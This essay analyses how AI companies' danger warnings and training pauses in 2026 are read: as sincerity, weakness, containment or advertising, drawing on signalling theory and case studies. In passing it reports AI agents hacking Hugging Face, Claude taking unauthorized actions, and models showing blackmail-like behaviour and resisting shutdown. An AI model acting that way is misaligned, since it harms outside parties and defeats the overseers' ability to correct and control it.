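Some concerned experts outside the AI companies have ties to people inside them. Paul Christiano, one of Alexander's examples of such an expert, and Amodei were OpenAI's two-person safety team in 2017. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported Christiano's view that there was a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon, so its readers were hearing from someone who had worked on the problem with Amodei for years. The hundreds of survey respondents who had barely thought about the problem are much more independent, but less informed.

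The larger problem is that a company can be both sincere and self-interested. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 20% chance that a company believes its warnings and doesn't use them for profit, a 40% chance that it believes them and also uses them for profit, and a 40% chance that it doesn't believe them at all. If new evidence is six times as likely to come from a company that believes its warnings as from one that doesn't, the chances become 30%, 60% and 10%. The critic should largely drop the idea that the company is faking its concern, but should also be more confident that it is profiting from a sincere fear.

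## Restraint read as weakness or as an attempt to hold a rival back

Customers and regulators mostly want to know whether a company means what it says about danger. A rival also wants to know how the company will behave if the rival keeps racing. When a company holds back, its rivals have a reason to do the same if they think the company means them no harm, but a reason to speed up if they think it can't take the pressure.

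### Goodwill and lack of resolve

A sender makes a concession when it gives up an advantage it could have kept. A concession can reveal benign intent, meaning that the sender would not exploit a rival who also held back. It can also reveal a lack of resolve, meaning that the sender would rather give way than accept the burdens of competing. Neither trait implies the other, since a peaceful government can be stubborn and an aggressive one can be exhausted.

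Suppose a rival thinks all four combinations equally likely until it sees the sender pause. The chances in this table are invented.

| Sender | Chance that it pauses | Rival's belief before | Rival's belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign and resolute | 0.4 | 25% | 20% |
| Benign and irresolute | 0.8 | 25% | 40% |
| Hostile and resolute | 0.1 | 25% | 5% |
| Hostile and irresolute | 0.7 | 25% | 35% |

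The rival now puts the chance of benign intent at 60% and the chance of lack of resolve at 75%, both up from 50%, so it has learned more about resolve than about intent. An official who says "they are weakening" has read this pause correctly, but would be wrong to add that it is no evidence of goodwill.

The result depends on how much pressure the sender was under. Without pressure to pause, an irresolute sender would be no more likely to pause than a resolute one. If benign senders had a 0.4 chance of pausing and hostile ones a 0.1 chance, regardless of resolve, a pause would raise the probability of benign intent to 80% and leave the probability of weak resolve at 50%.

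### Reassurance and coercive bargaining

States have faced this problem for much longer than AI companies have. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, compares two situations in which states signal to each other. In reassurance, a state plays down the conflict by trying to show that its goals are compatible with its rival's, so that the rival won't act against it. In coercive bargaining, two states already know they want the same thing, such as a piece of territory, and each plays up the conflict by trying to look more willing to fight for it than it may be.

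Yoder separates the content of a state's goals (how far its preferred outcome is from its rival's) from their intensity (how much it cares). A state may make small demands because it wants little, or because it wants a great deal but doesn't care enough to fight for it. An observer who sees only the demands can't tell which is true, so evidence of goodwill is easy to confuse with evidence of weak resolve.

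Yoder finds three reasons why reassurance is harder than showing resolve.

Power shifts make friendly behaviour less informative. A rising state has to be careful while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later, and a hostile one has an extra reason to behave well, since its rival might otherwise stop its rise. Yoder thinks this is why American observers had such trouble judging China in the early 2000s, when it had challenged little but would have behaved the same way if it was waiting to grow stronger. Threats are still informative, because a rising state that is willing to fight today will be more willing when it is stronger.

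Reassuring a rival is also risky, even for a state that is sincere. A leader who publicly vows to stand firm loses nothing by the vow if he means it, because he will never have to back down. But a peaceful state that cuts its forces is more vulnerable to everyone, including third parties. It also can't easily bind itself with a promise, because voters often prefer toughness and may not punish a leader who abandons a concession to an adversary. Yoder cites experiments in which leaders suffered less political damage from breaking an assurance than from breaking a threat, or suffered none.

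Finally, it can be hard to tell which issue explains an act. China's claims in the South China Sea could be about natural resources, military power, control of shipping or national identity, and the United States cares much more about some of these than others. A state that wants to reassure a rival has an incentive to name the motive the rival minds least, as Nazi Germany did when it said that it only wanted to reunite ethnic Germans. In bargaining, however, a state gains by being honest about its priorities. In the 1960s the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable.

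Observers often can't tell which of these situations they are in because both can happen at once. Washington and Beijing, for example, bargain over Taiwan while the United States remains unsure what China wants from the international economic order. Even a threat has to include some reassurance, since a target that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to comply. The sender has to look determined enough to carry out the threat, but not so hostile that giving in seems pointless.

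### How large a concession has to be

Yoder doesn't rule out reassurance. In an earlier theoretical paper, *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) found that trustworthy states can reassure each other with costly signals if they are willing to risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are.

In a simplified example, a peaceful state loses 2 points for each unit of arms it gives up, and an aggressive state loses 6 because it also gives up forces it meant to use. If the rival responds by relaxing, the peaceful state gains 4 points from cooperation and the aggressive state gains 6 from taking advantage, so the peaceful state will give up at most 2 units and the aggressive state at most 1. Both would cut half a unit, so a cut that small doesn't distinguish them, and neither would cut 3. Only a cut of more than 1 unit and no more than 2 shows that the state is peaceful.

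Yoder's first two difficulties can remove this gap. If the aggressive state is rising, it may gain 12 by keeping its rival relaxed until it is stronger, and it would then match the peaceful state's cut of 2 units. If the peaceful state has other enemies, it may lose 4 for each unit it cuts, and it would then refuse to cut more than 1. In either case, no concession distinguishes the peaceful state from the aggressive one.

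Kydd applied the theory to the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. The cuts could have meant that the Soviet Union no longer wanted to compete or, because its economy was in trouble, that it could no longer afford to. They left it less able to attack, so Western governments were safer whichever explanation was right. When the sender can reverse a concession in a week, the other side's safety depends on the sender's motives.

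### The image of the adversary

Governments judge each concession partly by what they already believe about the state making it. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, studied the incentives that make states suspicious and the habits of mind that keep them suspicious. In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) examined how steps that make one state safer tend to make others less safe. He argued that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm and when each side expects the other to cooperate.

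That expectation depends on the image each side has of the other. In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis argued that officials fit new information to the image they already hold. This is sometimes sensible, because most acts are ambiguous and nobody should abandon a well-supported belief over one awkward fact. It becomes a mistake when people count an act as support for their image even though it fits the opposite image just as well.

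Jervis contrasted officials who think an adversary is frightened, and so expect a concession to calm it, with officials who think it is an aggressor testing for weakness, and so expect the same concession to invite further demands. The second group will also tend to see the adversary's own concessions as a sign that pressure is working.

John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State for most of the 1950s, is the standard example. The political scientist Ole Holsti found that when Dulles thought Soviet policy had become less hostile, he attributed the change to Soviet weakness, and his general opinion of the Soviet Union didn't improve. Dulles may have been right about some of those concessions. But if he would have explained any concession this way, the Soviet Union could not have reassured him.

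Experiments suggest that this habit is common. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments on members of the American public, using the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. Costly signals of peace were most likely to change the minds of people who needed reassurance least, so the signals drove opinions further apart.

Kertzer and his co-authors explain this as motivated scepticism, the tendency to dismiss information that conflicts with one's wider beliefs. The widening gap alone doesn't prove this, because audiences with different prior beliefs can move apart even when they reason correctly. Stronger evidence is that the suspicious didn't change most, even though they had more room to become trusting than people who were trusting already.

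People may also doubt concessions more than threats. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of the US public, found that people took the mobilisation of a small part of a foreign army as a credible sign of aggression, but did not take the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. A government may therefore need a much larger friendly step to undo the impression made by one hostile step.

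Officials may do no better than the public. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens and concluded that political scientists overstate the difference between them. Working in groups doesn't remove the problem. With Carly Wayne, Mitsuru Mukaigawara and Marcus Holmes, he found that groups initially rated an adversary's resolve higher than individuals did, then changed their minds less when given new information. A committee that has decided its rival is determined to race might not read a pause as weakness, but the pause might not change its view of the rival at all.

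All these experiments were about armies and treaties, and nobody's company or country was at stake. They are good evidence that people read the same concession differently, but they are not good evidence of how strongly an AI company's executives would react to a competitor's pause.

### Weakness and containment are different readings

Audiences that read restraint as weakness think the sender is losing the will or the ability to compete. The Washington Free Beacon's editorial *Hey Dario* (2026), about Amodei's call for a slowdown, warned that worldwide pacing would mean "ceding the American edge in AI development". It repeated a comparison with Robert Oppenheimer, who told President Truman after the atomic bombings that he had blood on his hands. Truman later called him a "crybaby scientist". The editors also called Amodei a phony, but they worried more about his nerve than about his motives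 towards China.

In the containment reading, by contrast, the rival believes that the sender is strong and wants to stay ahead, and sees a proposal for mutual restraint as a way to stop it from catching up. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, who said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. China had spent years narrowing the gap and regarded AI as a "core sovereignty capability".

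A rival may reject a proposal for restraint whether it sees the offer as a sign of weakness or as an attempt to hold it back, so its refusal doesn't reveal which reading it holds, but its reaction to different terms would. A rival that sees weakness should expect a better offer if it waits, or accept and cheat. A rival that fears being held back should become more interested if the terms let it catch up.

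Suppose the leader's capability is 100 and rises by 2 points a month, while the rival's is 80 and rises by 4. Without an agreement, they draw level after 10 months, and after a year the rival leads by 4 points. A year-long freeze would keep the leader 20 points ahead, and so would limiting both to 2 points a month. But if both agreed to a ceiling of 110, the leader would reach it in 5 months and the rival would draw level after 7.5. All three agreements apply the same rule to both sides, but only the ceiling lets the rival catch up.

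Yoder's argument about arms control implies that the ceiling would be the best evidence of goodwill. A hostile state would sign an agreement that favoured itself, so an agreement reassures the other side only when it favours the other side. Such offers are rare because a peaceful leader has to accept being more vulnerable to make one.

Other terms help to tell the readings apart.

| Term | A sender that has lost its nerve | A sender protecting its lead | A sender seeking mutual safety |
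|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on capability | Takes whatever the rival will accept | Wants a freeze or an equal speed limit | Would accept a ceiling that both can reach |
| Who moves first | Slows down without waiting | Wants the rival bound first | Takes a limited step and asks for one in return |
| Inspection | Accepts inspectors without sending any | Wants to inspect more than it shows | Accepts the same access on both sides |
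| Export controls | Offers to lift them to get a deal | Keeps them whatever the rival does | Would ease some for verified compliance |
| If the rival refuses | Keeps slowing | Speeds up or adds restrictions | Resumes, but keeps the offer open |

The columns overlap. A sender that wants mutual safety but distrusts its rival may keep export controls too, so no single term shows which column a proposal belongs in. Amodei's proposal had features of the last two columns, since he offered to let outsiders into his own company first but also wanted democracies to keep their lead.

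### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed model development before it had any agreement with its competitors. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company cited its agents' attack on Hugging Face and early evidence, which it had recognised on 7 August, that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities.

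OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company didn't plan to pass this on to customers. Sam Altman said OpenAI would ship new models soon and the pause would affect later ones.

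Some coverage described OpenAI's announcement of a pause as a loss of nerve. Axios' headline, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), presented it as giving way in a contest. The previous Friday, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. But Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called OpenAI's pause a positive sign, and Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom said that the effort looked genuine but that market pressure would affect how long it lasted.

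OpenAI was under heavy pressure to act because its agents had just broken into another company, and it could hardly have kept training in the same environment without repairing it. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, argued in a post quoted by the Washington Free Beacon that the risk of lawsuits and the demands of customers already gave OpenAI and Anthropic good business reasons to make their models more reliable. If so, the two-week pause is weak evidence of either goodwill or lost nerve, because a ruthless and determined company would have made the repairs too. The decision to hold the largest run is better evidence of caution. OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment before proceeding, which goes further than repairing a test environment.

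About two weeks later Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments in which it runs models. What competitors did after the earlier pause doesn't fit neatly under slowing down, exploiting that pause or ignoring it.

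Anthropic may therefore have already begun its pause when Axios described OpenAI as the first to blink, even though OpenAI announced its pause first. Anthropic's pause also isn't good evidence that one lab's restraint leads another to reciprocate, since each company had its own rogue agents to deal with. A widely followed commentator known as Roon suggested that the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* had led to both pauses, but the rogue-agent incidents would be enough to explain them.

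Anthropic went on competing for customers in the same weeks. On 1 September OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) contrasts this warning with Anthropic's new versions of its Fable and Mythos models, which answered complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Tightens Security Measures for Astra Model* (2026) had reported on 10 August, eight days before OpenAI announced its pause, that Anthropic was easing some restrictions on Fable. This timing counts against the impression that Anthropic was exploiting a rival's caution. It was responding to unhappy customers, whether or not OpenAI's troubles encouraged it.

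As of 2 September, only these two leading labs had revealed a pause, by Nolan's count. Any other company that slowed down did not announce it, so the slowdown could not have reassured anyone.

OpenAI also announced the two-week pause only after it had ended, too late to test whether rivals would reciprocate. Competitors could respond only to the hold on the largest run, which they could not verify and OpenAI could end at any time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

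### China's risk framework of September 2026

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, China released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. It covers risks from autonomous agents, cyber threats from frontier models and recursive self-improvement, according to The News International. Amodei had described similar dangers. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, said Amodei and the Chinese government had "more common ground" than people might assume.

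Americans who followed Chinese policy closely tended to take such documents seriously. When the previous version appeared in September 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as a comprehensive account of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understood AI risks. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), went further and counted version 3.0 among the signs that China might be willing to coordinate. MIRI wants an international halt to superintelligence development, so it had a reason to look for willing partners. But it also cited a speech by Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang at Davos in January 2025 and the agreement on AI and nuclear weapons that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached in November 2024.

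The framework seems to have gone unnoticed in most of the American debate that week. The Washington Free Beacon's editorial, published the same day, discussed China only as an opponent in an arms race, though its editors may not yet have heard the news. Four days earlier, Thorbecke (2026) had already written in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that most people assumed cooperation with Beijing on frontier risks to be impossible, and that many saw China itself as the safety threat. People who held that view and never read the framework missed the signal rather than misreading it.

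An American who did read the framework would have had reason to doubt it, because China gives up little by publishing a list of risks. But there was also reason for interest, because the framework gives guidance to Chinese developers and would mislead them if it exaggerated the dangers beyond what officials believed. A document that a government writes for its own industry can be better evidence of what that government believes than a speech to foreigners.

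A government can believe AI is dangerous and still be unwilling to slow down. China's latest five-year plan makes the use of AI one of its main development strategies, and local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) points out that China had overtaken the United States in AI research citations, patents and the rollout of robots, which gave it little reason to stop. In July, China launched its own international AI organisation, whose 29 founding members did not include the US, the UK or the EU. Euronews notes that China had also signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, so it was building an alternative to Western-led cooperation without abandoning it.

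Yoder's problem of identifying the issue applies here. China might want to control autonomous agents because it fears losing control of AI, because it wants to keep political control of its internet, or because reliable agents would help its factories. Only the first motive suggests that it would accept limits on its most capable models. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by a participant in unofficial U.S.-China talks, adds that Chinese officials and companies understand "AI safety" mainly as practical matters such as content rules, copyright and American chip restrictions. An American and a Chinese official could therefore agree that AI safety is urgent while thinking of different problems.

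The chip restrictions might make Chinese cooperation more informative. Yoder suggests that a declining power can hedge by imposing limited containment whatever its rival does, which leaves a hostile rival with less to gain by pretending to be friendly. If Beijing accepted inspections while Washington kept the restrictions in place, it would be hard to argue that Beijing had done so to get them lifted. But the restrictions also give a well-meaning China a reason not to cooperate. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek found signs of this kind of spiral in surveys in both countries, especially among Chinese respondents. Asking people to take the other side's perspective often made them favour escalation.

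### Anthropic's dispute with the defence department

In early 2026 Anthropic was in a dispute with the US defence department, which was paying the company at the time. The Washington Free Beacon describes the dispute as a conflict over who decides how the American military can use advanced AI. Axios reported that the department had asked two major defence contractors how much they relied on Anthropic's Claude, a first step towards naming the company a "supply chain risk". The government usually reserves that penalty for companies from adversary countries.

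Anthropic's restraint was hard to mistake for weakness in this case. A company that gave way easily would have accepted the military's terms once its contract and its business with other contractors were in danger. Anthropic kept to its limits, which is evidence of resolve. It is also some evidence that Anthropic would accept losses for its principles, although a company might also resist because its staff or other customers would object if it gave in.

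The department had reason to treat the dispute as coercive bargaining. It knew that Anthropic wanted something different, but it needed to find out how strongly. Threatening the company's other customers was a way to test that, and to show other suppliers that the department was determined too. Whether Anthropic's concern was sincere did not matter to the department in this position, because a sincere supplier that refuses an order is as much of an obstacle as an insincere one, and perhaps a more lasting one.

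Each side also needed to reassure the other while standing firm. Anthropic had to persuade the department that it would hold to a few limits but wouldn't claim a veto over military operations in general. The department had to persuade Anthropic that giving way on these limits wouldn't lead to further demands. The penalty made this harder, because treating a domestic supplier like a foreign adversary suggests that the government sees the whole relationship as hostile, not only the disputed terms.

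The dispute then became part of Anthropic's image. In September the Free Beacon's editors introduced Amodei's call for a slowdown by recalling his "showdown this winter" with the department. Depending on how they had judged his refusal in February, readers could see the essay as more obstruction of the military or as further proof that he meant what he said. The essay itself contained very little that would have settled the question.

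### When the leader holds back

Rivals who don't know the size of a developer's lead might take a voluntary pause as a sign of confidence rather than weakness, because a developer that is far ahead can pause and keep its lead. A developer that is six months ahead and pauses for one month is still five months ahead, while one with a one-month lead would lose it.

This argument is sound, but a pause is poor evidence of caution when the leader gives up so little by pausing. The same pause by the developer with a one-month lead is better evidence, provided nothing forced it to stop.

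eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) reported that Anthropic had pulled ahead of OpenAI over the previous year, with annualised revenue above $65 billion and a leading coding tool. Astra may have put OpenAI ahead technically, but the company had no clear commercial lead when it paused. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, thought the stock market would probably have reacted strongly if OpenAI had been a public company. Investors seldom punish a display of strength, so Heath evidently thought they would see the pause as a real cost.

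Anthropic was ahead in September, so weakness was an unlikely explanation for Amodei's call to slow down, but its lead made it more plausible that he wanted to hold rivals back. A leader could answer that suspicion by proposing a limit that its rivals could also reach, or by pausing long enough to risk its lead. American officials who already saw slowing down as weak would have liked either offer even less.

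## Warnings of danger read as advertising

People who read a warning as advertising think the sender has built something powerful and calls it dangerous to get attention, whereas people who read restraint as weakness think the sender is struggling to compete. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, saying that criminals might misuse it. Sam Altman of OpenAI called this "fear-based marketing", according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*. OpenAI soon released its own security tool, also with restricted access. Altman may have come to see the danger, or he may have decided that restricting access was effective marketing.

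### From danger to sales

The advertising argument has four steps:

1. A dangerous model must be a capable one.
2. Customers and investors pay for capability.
3. So warnings of danger raise a developer's revenue or valuation.
4. So developers give the warnings for that purpose.

Step 1 is most convincing for hacking. Finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to attack it or repair it, so a bank that hears a model could break into banks also learns that the model could find the bank's own weaknesses before attackers do. The step is less convincing when a model misbehaves. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in its share filing that AI models, including its own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. A model needs some skill to do that, but a customer who wants a reliable assistant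 will see the behaviour as a defect.

Step 2 is broadly true, but nobody can buy a model that its developer withholds. The developer gains only if the warning makes its other products or its shares more attractive. It could also advertise the same ability without alarming anyone, by publishing test scores or solved mathematical problems. Suppose a positive announcement would bring in $10 million and a warning brings in $8 million. The company earns more from the warning than from silence, but $2 million less than it could have. Step 3 is therefore a reason to issue warnings only if they bring in more than the alternatives.

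Warnings of danger may not work as advertising. Rob Walker, who writes about branding for Fast Company, thinks AI companies are damaging their own image. He cites a March 2026 NBC poll in which 57% of respondents said the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, and points out that successful technology brands such as Apple "led with wonder, not worry". But people had other reasons to dislike AI, and a company can be unpopular with the public while selling well to businesses. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, doubts that even building the most capable models is the best sales pitch.

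Step 4 wouldn't follow even if the first three steps were true. A surgeon earns a fee by recommending an operation, but the fee doesn't show that the patient was healthy. To show that a company issued a warning because it would benefit, a critic needs evidence that the company would have kept quiet without the benefit. Warnings that make poor advertisements can help test this. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to The State of AI. That statement would probably not attract customers. But Hubinger was giving a personal view, so the remark is better evidence of what Anthropic's researchers believe than of why its executives publish warnings.

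### Why secrecy hides the proof

When a developer withholds a model because it is dangerous, outsiders can't examine the best evidence of the danger. Publishing the model or the method of attack would let anyone confirm the claim, but it would also let them misuse what was published. An honest developer and one that exaggerates can therefore make the same announcement and give the same reason for not proving it.

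Suppose a developer gains G by exaggerating and loses L if outsiders expose it, which they do with probability q. Exaggerating pays when

G > qL

If a developer gains 3 units by exaggerating a danger and loses 10 if exposed, exaggerating is profitable on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 30%. A claim that many people will soon be able to check is therefore more believable than the same claim about something that will stay secret. A developer is less deterred by the risk of exposure if it expects to sell its shares before anyone can check.

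The absence of harm doesn't expose an exaggeration, because a successful precaution also leaves no harm behind.

Developers can sometimes prove that a danger is real without giving others the means to cause harm. They can give independent testers access, or wait to publish flaws until other companies have fixed them. They can also publish a "hash" of a document, a short code that anyone can later check against the original. A match shows that the developer had the document when the hash was published, but not that its contents are correct.

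A developer can also demonstrate the skill on something nobody uses yet. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, describes two attacks that the company's researchers found using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could discuss them openly.

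Some claims are easier to check than others. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the secret keys. An attack that only makes a cipher faster to break may still take far too long to run, so outsiders have to check a proof instead. A computer can do much of the checking, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem it checked matches the claim.

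Three cases show how much depends on who can check.

| | GPT-2, 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Cryptographic weaknesses, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer withheld | The full model, for nine months | General access to the model | The algorithms affected, the methods and the discovery dates |
| Who could check | Research partners, then anyone able to build a copy | Selected organisations and government testers | The US government, which informed Britain |
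| Early reactions | Charges of hype and of obstructing research | "Fear-based marketing" | Confusion about the severity, and charges of recklessness |
| What outsiders learned | The text was convincing, but little misuse appeared | The hacking ability was real | The discovery was new and valid |

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. It published a paper, some samples and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or abuse. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right, but newspapers reported that the model was too dangerous to release. Anima Anandkumar, a researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the model, spreading fear and making the work harder to reproduce.

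OpenAI had no commercial product that February, so it had no sales to increase, but it did need money. It set up a profit-making arm the next month, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. The publicity may have helped attract the investment, but the model itself could also have impressed investors.

Outsiders could soon check for themselves. OpenAI released larger versions of the model in May and August, and in August two recent Brown University graduates published their own full-sized copy, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. When OpenAI released its own full-sized version in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its research partners had found that people thought the model's writing fairly credible and that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda.

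The immediate danger from GPT-2 was probably smaller than many readers of the February 2019 headlines imagined. That doesn't make the warning dishonest, since OpenAI had expressed its doubts from the start, and few people had a model of that size to misuse before August. The delay may or may not have prevented harm. It also gave later critics an example of an AI company that warned of danger and then released the model anyway, and some of them recalled GPT-2 when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview seven years later.

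### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. These organisations could judge the model's hacking ability better than most outsiders, but they had a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had less at stake. It reported in December 2026 that Mythos Preview had in April become the first model to beat its small, weakly defended test network.

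That result and the July cryptography paper make it hard to argue that Anthropic made up the model's abilities. They are weaker evidence that releasing it would have been dangerous, since a test network with poor defences is much easier to attack than a well-run bank. Gary Marcus's complaint about how soon the model went on sale doesn't settle that question either, because the model was sold with guardrails and nobody saw what an unrestricted release would have done.

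Organisations that don't sell AI models gave similar warnings. In June, intelligence agencies from the Five Eyes alliance told governments and businesses to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, saying that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. The agencies may have relied partly on what AI companies had told them, but they employ hackers and can test such claims themselves.

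An industry warning from August is weaker evidence. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the two companies, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others warned that organisations had only months to prepare. Some signatories sell security products, so warning about attacks is a fairly direct way for them to increase demand.

### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

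In late November, rumours spread that AI models were close to breaking the world's encryption. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack that unreleased models had found on standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical and didn't affect today's encryption (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). The next day, Walsh accused staff at Anthropic and OpenAI of knowingly causing harm with vague, ominous statements (2026, *Anthropic's AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn't break anything*).

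On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography already in use. Walsh was right that the 30 November paper broke nothing, as Anthropic had admitted, but he treated it as the whole explanation for the rumours. He had no evidence that the companies meant to cause a panic, and a company seeking publicity would have had little reason to admit that its discovery had no practical use.

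The government's own message confused people. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) compares two notices from the same day. In one, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In the other, the NSA and two more agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true, because the NSA used the first notice to urge operators of the most sensitive networks to change their encryption faster, and a weakness that only a foreign state could exploit would be a serious threat to them but a remote one to everyone else. But each audience could read the notice meant for the other, and Caputo and colleagues report that even security experts struggled to judge the danger.

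The first outside confirmation came from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid, and "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's paper. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms.

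The centre doesn't sell AI models, so it is a more credible source than a developer. But it had learned of the discovery from the US through classified channels and may have relied on American analysis. It also has a reason to stress the danger, because it wants organisations to replace their old encryption, and Whitehouse used the occasion to insist that its deadlines "aren't optional". However, he didn't change those deadlines, with the highest-priority systems still due by the end of 2030, and he said that people shouldn't worry about their bank accounts. An official trying to frighten people into upgrading would probably have said something more alarming.

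On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. A few days earlier, *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation about AI's ability* (Wheatley, 2026) had reported that cryptographers were organising in response to the rumours. The companies restricted access to the findings, so most cryptographers still couldn't examine them. Proving the claim in public would be difficult even without revealing the method, because a forged signature, for example, would show attackers which signature scheme to study.

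The statement was good publicity for both companies' models. But the companies also said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, at a time when people were ready to believe something much worse. They moved up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. That takes money and engineers, and a company that had made up the danger would have little reason to hurry. The calm tone may also have been self-interested, since a panic might have led governments to restrict the research. The discovery is therefore well supported, but the companies' reasons for announcing it as they did remain contested.

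Some people who believed the companies still criticized them. The commentator Graham Lovelace accepted that the discoveries were real but complained that nobody had paused to ask, "Should we be doing this?" The companies, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, answered that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

### What the fall in bitcoin measured

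Bitcoin owners authorise payments with digital signatures, so anyone who could forge those signatures could steal coins. On 3 December bitcoin's price fell about 13%, to as low as $50,926. James Butterfill, head of research at the investment firm CoinShares, thought fears following the NSA's call explained a significant part of the selling, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). The companies' joint statement came two days later, so it did not cause the fall. When the statement appeared, bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 but lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to the Rupture Brief.

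Traders who thought the danger was invented would have had little reason to sell unless they expected others to. But the size of the fall exaggerates how much traders believed in the danger. *Bitcoin buckles as AI rattles encryption* (Mawson, 2026) lists other pressures, including a $6.3 billion theft from the Binance exchange in October, uncertainty over US regulation and expectations of tighter monetary policy. Inquisitr adds that forced closures of traders' positions passed $2.2 billion in 24 hours, and forced selling lowers the price regardless of what anyone believes about cryptography. The price also depends on how quickly bitcoin's developers respond. Gautam Chhugani, an analyst at Bernstein, called it a prediction market on whether they would upgrade in time (quoted in *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse*, Tangermann, 2026).

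The traders were also responding to a government agency. Their selling is some evidence that people believe a warning from the NSA, but not that they would have believed Anthropic or OpenAI alone.

### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. In the filing, known as an S-1, it wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing.

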